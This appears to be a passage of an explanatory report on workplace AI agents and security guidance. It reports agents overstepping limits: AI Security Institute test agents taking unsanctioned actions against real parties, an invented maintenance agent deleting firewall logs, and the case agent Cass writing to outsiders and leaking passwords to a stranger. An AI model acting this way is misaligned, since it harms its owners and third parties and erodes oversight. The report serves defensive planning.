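The insider comparison still helps employers with one thing, planning for the damage an agent can do with valid access. A password check will not stop an agent that has the password. This is why even the six agencies, who prefer to treat agents as IT systems, warn that an attacker could use a compromised agent as an "insider threat" while it appears to work normally. Employers can sensibly limit an agent's access and watch for misuse, as they would with a human insider. But they need software engineers more than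 a disciplinary procedure to find out why an agent went wrong and repair it.

### How common the problem is

Nobody has a reliable count of the agents that staff run without permission. OpenClaw is easy to hide because it runs on an ordinary computer and takes instructions through a chat app. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) tells business owners that someone in their company has connected an AI tool to something like an inbox or a customer system, "probably this quarter". Heaton, who writes for a technology advisory firm in Sheffield, is guessing, but the guess is plausible.

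Many of the reports come from companies that sell protection. *AI Agent Security Risks*, by the security company Huntress, says the company has found agents with "tenant-wide permissions", meaning access across an organisation's whole cloud account. Okta sells software for managing identities and access. In its *AI agents are the new insider threat*, Gautam, the security chief of the grocery-delivery company Instacart, describes users who give agents the same full access they have themselves, tire of approval requests and eventually tell the agent to "stop asking for permission". These accounts make it believable that over-trusted agents exist in real companies, but they don't show what proportion of companies have one.

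DTEX's *Uncovering the Top Risks of AI Agents and How to Mitigate Them* helps explain why counting is difficult. DTEX, which sells software for monitoring employees, examined an agent that simulates mouse clicks and keystrokes. The agent's recorded activity looked like a person's, and the main clue was which programs had started it. When an agent runs in a web browser, a company's logs show that someone visited the agent's site, but the company has to inspect the web traffic to learn what the agent did there.

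DTEX also worries that employees will use agents to hold several jobs at once without telling anyone. Among other remedies, it suggests reviewing what staff type into AI tools, where appropriate. This might well reveal a hidden agent like Cass, but it would also put staff under close surveillance. Some might respond by moving their agents to their own laptops, where the company would see even less.

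Badly configured agents are easier to count because researchers can find them from outside. Jamieson O'Reilly found hundreds of exposed OpenClaw installations this way. Such a search can miss a well-configured agent that an employee has connected to the company's accounts without asking, and that agent may still be vulnerable to someone like George. The search also gives little indication of how many exposed installations belong to businesses.

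Incidents at named organisations are better documented, but many of them involve specialists. Summer Yue worked on AI safety at Meta when her agent deleted her emails, and the attack through Cline reached people who were using a coding assistant. In a third case, on 28 July 2026, the security team at the UK government's AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a routine test. The institute had given agents a cyber security challenge and run it 122 times across several models. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations on the live internet, which occurred in 10 of the runs (about 8%).

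How agents behave in a hacking exercise is a poor guide to how they would behave in an accounts department, where attacking somebody would rarely help with the work. Employers can learn more from how the institute detected the incident. Its staff noticed unusual data leaving the network, a standard way of catching human insiders. They contained the incident within roughly an hour of discovering it, without first needing to know what the agents were trying to do.

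### Official advice in 2026

The Australian Signals Directorate guidance, which six agencies issued in May 2026, recommends that organisations use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access. It also suggests that organisations consider simplifying or dropping a task, which might be safer than giving it to an agent.

Much of the longer list would be familiar to anyone who manages computer accounts. Each agent should have its own identity and the least access its task requires. People should approve important decisions, and an agent should stop and refer uncertain situations to a person. It should not be able to increase its own permissions or alter its own activity logs. The guidance illustrates the last point with an invented maintenance agent that can write to any file. Someone outside the privileged IT group asks it to install a security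 update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because its permissions allow it to delete the logs and it does not check whether the person asking has the same right.

The NCSC's summary in New Business focuses more on who is in charge. Before connecting an agent to real systems, an organisation should decide who owns it, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it. These people should also have an incentive to step in, which is sensible because few managers will want to switch off an agent that is helping them meet their targets.

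The advice became more urgent on 4 August, when the NCSC responded to incidents in which AI models had acted without permission on the open internet during tests. UK Defence Journal's *UK cyber agency warns over frontier AI behaviour* quotes the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, who called the incidents "a serious reminder" of the risks.

Interim technical advice followed on 20 August, with formal guidance to come later. Mascellino (2026), in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, reports that the agency told organisations not to rely only on the safeguards built into a model or the software around it. It said riskier agents should run in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach, with credentials that expire quickly and network connections blocked unless the task needs them. When estimating how much damage an agent could do, organisations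 should include every API key and every account the agent is logged in to. Staff should be able to halt an agent at once, if necessary by cutting its connection to the language model.

Heaton thinks the best part of the August advice is that it starts with how much freedom the agent needs. At the lowest level, the agent only makes suggestions and a person acts on them. At the next, it acts but a person approves each step. At the highest, it acts alone, which calls for the strongest controls. Cass mostly worked at the highest level, and the written accounts describe hardly any of those controls.

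The two sets of recommendations largely agree, but the NCSC helped to write both, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. They rest mainly on established security practice, and nobody has published a trial comparing companies that follow them with companies that don't. The restriction to low-risk tasks would also make agents less useful, because many of the jobs that make them attractive involve money, customers or private information. It would probably have allowed Cass to report the pothole but not to run a shop with a bank card.

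Smaller employers can adopt a simpler version. *Setting up an AI agent correctly part 2 six safeguards*, from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, recommends treating an agent "a little like" an employee and keeping its access narrow. For instance, an agent that summarises and forwards emails does not need to delete database records. ICAEW's *Cyber roundup new AI agent risks and how to address them* recommends training staff with AI scenarios they might meet in their own roles. *The hidden dangers of agentic AI deployments*, from the law firm Mishcon de Reya, advises that an agent with all three parts of the lethal trifecta should not operate without human approval or another reliable check.

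### What each control would have done for Cass

Five controls from this advice and the earlier episodes would cover most of what went wrong, but no single one covers everything. Human approval of outgoing messages would have caught the letter to the MP, the pitches for the mug and the leak, if website posts counted as messages and somebody read them properly. It also takes the most time. Each agent in the Bottleneck Labs trial sent about 400 emails in three days, and at 30 seconds an email, a person would have spent more than three hours checking one agent's emails.

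Approving each new recipient would take much less time. Fry could have stopped Cass from writing to the MP, the technology editor or the Science Museum. Approval wouldn't have stopped the leak in the group chat, because the team itself had introduced George. Keeping the passwords out of Cass's context would have prevented that leak, and Cass could still have used the accounts.

Neither measure would have reduced the paperclip bill. The builders needed to cap what they paid for the language model. Setting that cap with the company that hosts the model would also have limited what a thief could spend with a leaked API key for that service.

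In the table, "least privilege" means Cass can reach only the accounts and recipients a task needs, and never sees a password. "No access for strangers" means only its owners can send it messages, although it can still read web pages.

| Control | Letter to the MP | Paperclip bill | Mug-shop outreach | Leak to George | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own identity | Would not stop the letter, but would show who wrote it if software also enforced the signature | No effect | Little effect, since Cass told the editor it was an AI | Would not stop the leak, but owners could cancel Cass's access without changing their own | Low, though some people may ignore messages from an agent |
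| Least privilege | Stops it, if Cass can write only to the council | No effect on token costs | Limits which accounts and contacts Cass can use | Protects the passwords, though George could still ask for other information | Medium, because someone must set up access for each task |
| Spending cap | No effect | Stops it at the chosen amount, if the cap covers tokens | Limits the number of messages indirectly | Would not stop the leak, but limits some of the spending a thief could do | Low, though it may end a task just before it succeeds |
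| Human approval of outgoing messages | Stops it, if Fry reads the letter | No effect | Stops unwanted pitches | Stops it, if approval covers chats and public posts | High, because a person must read everything Cass sends |
| No access for strangers | No effect | No effect | Would not stop the pitches, but blocks any replies | Stops it | High for a shop, which needs to hear from customers, and low for private errands |
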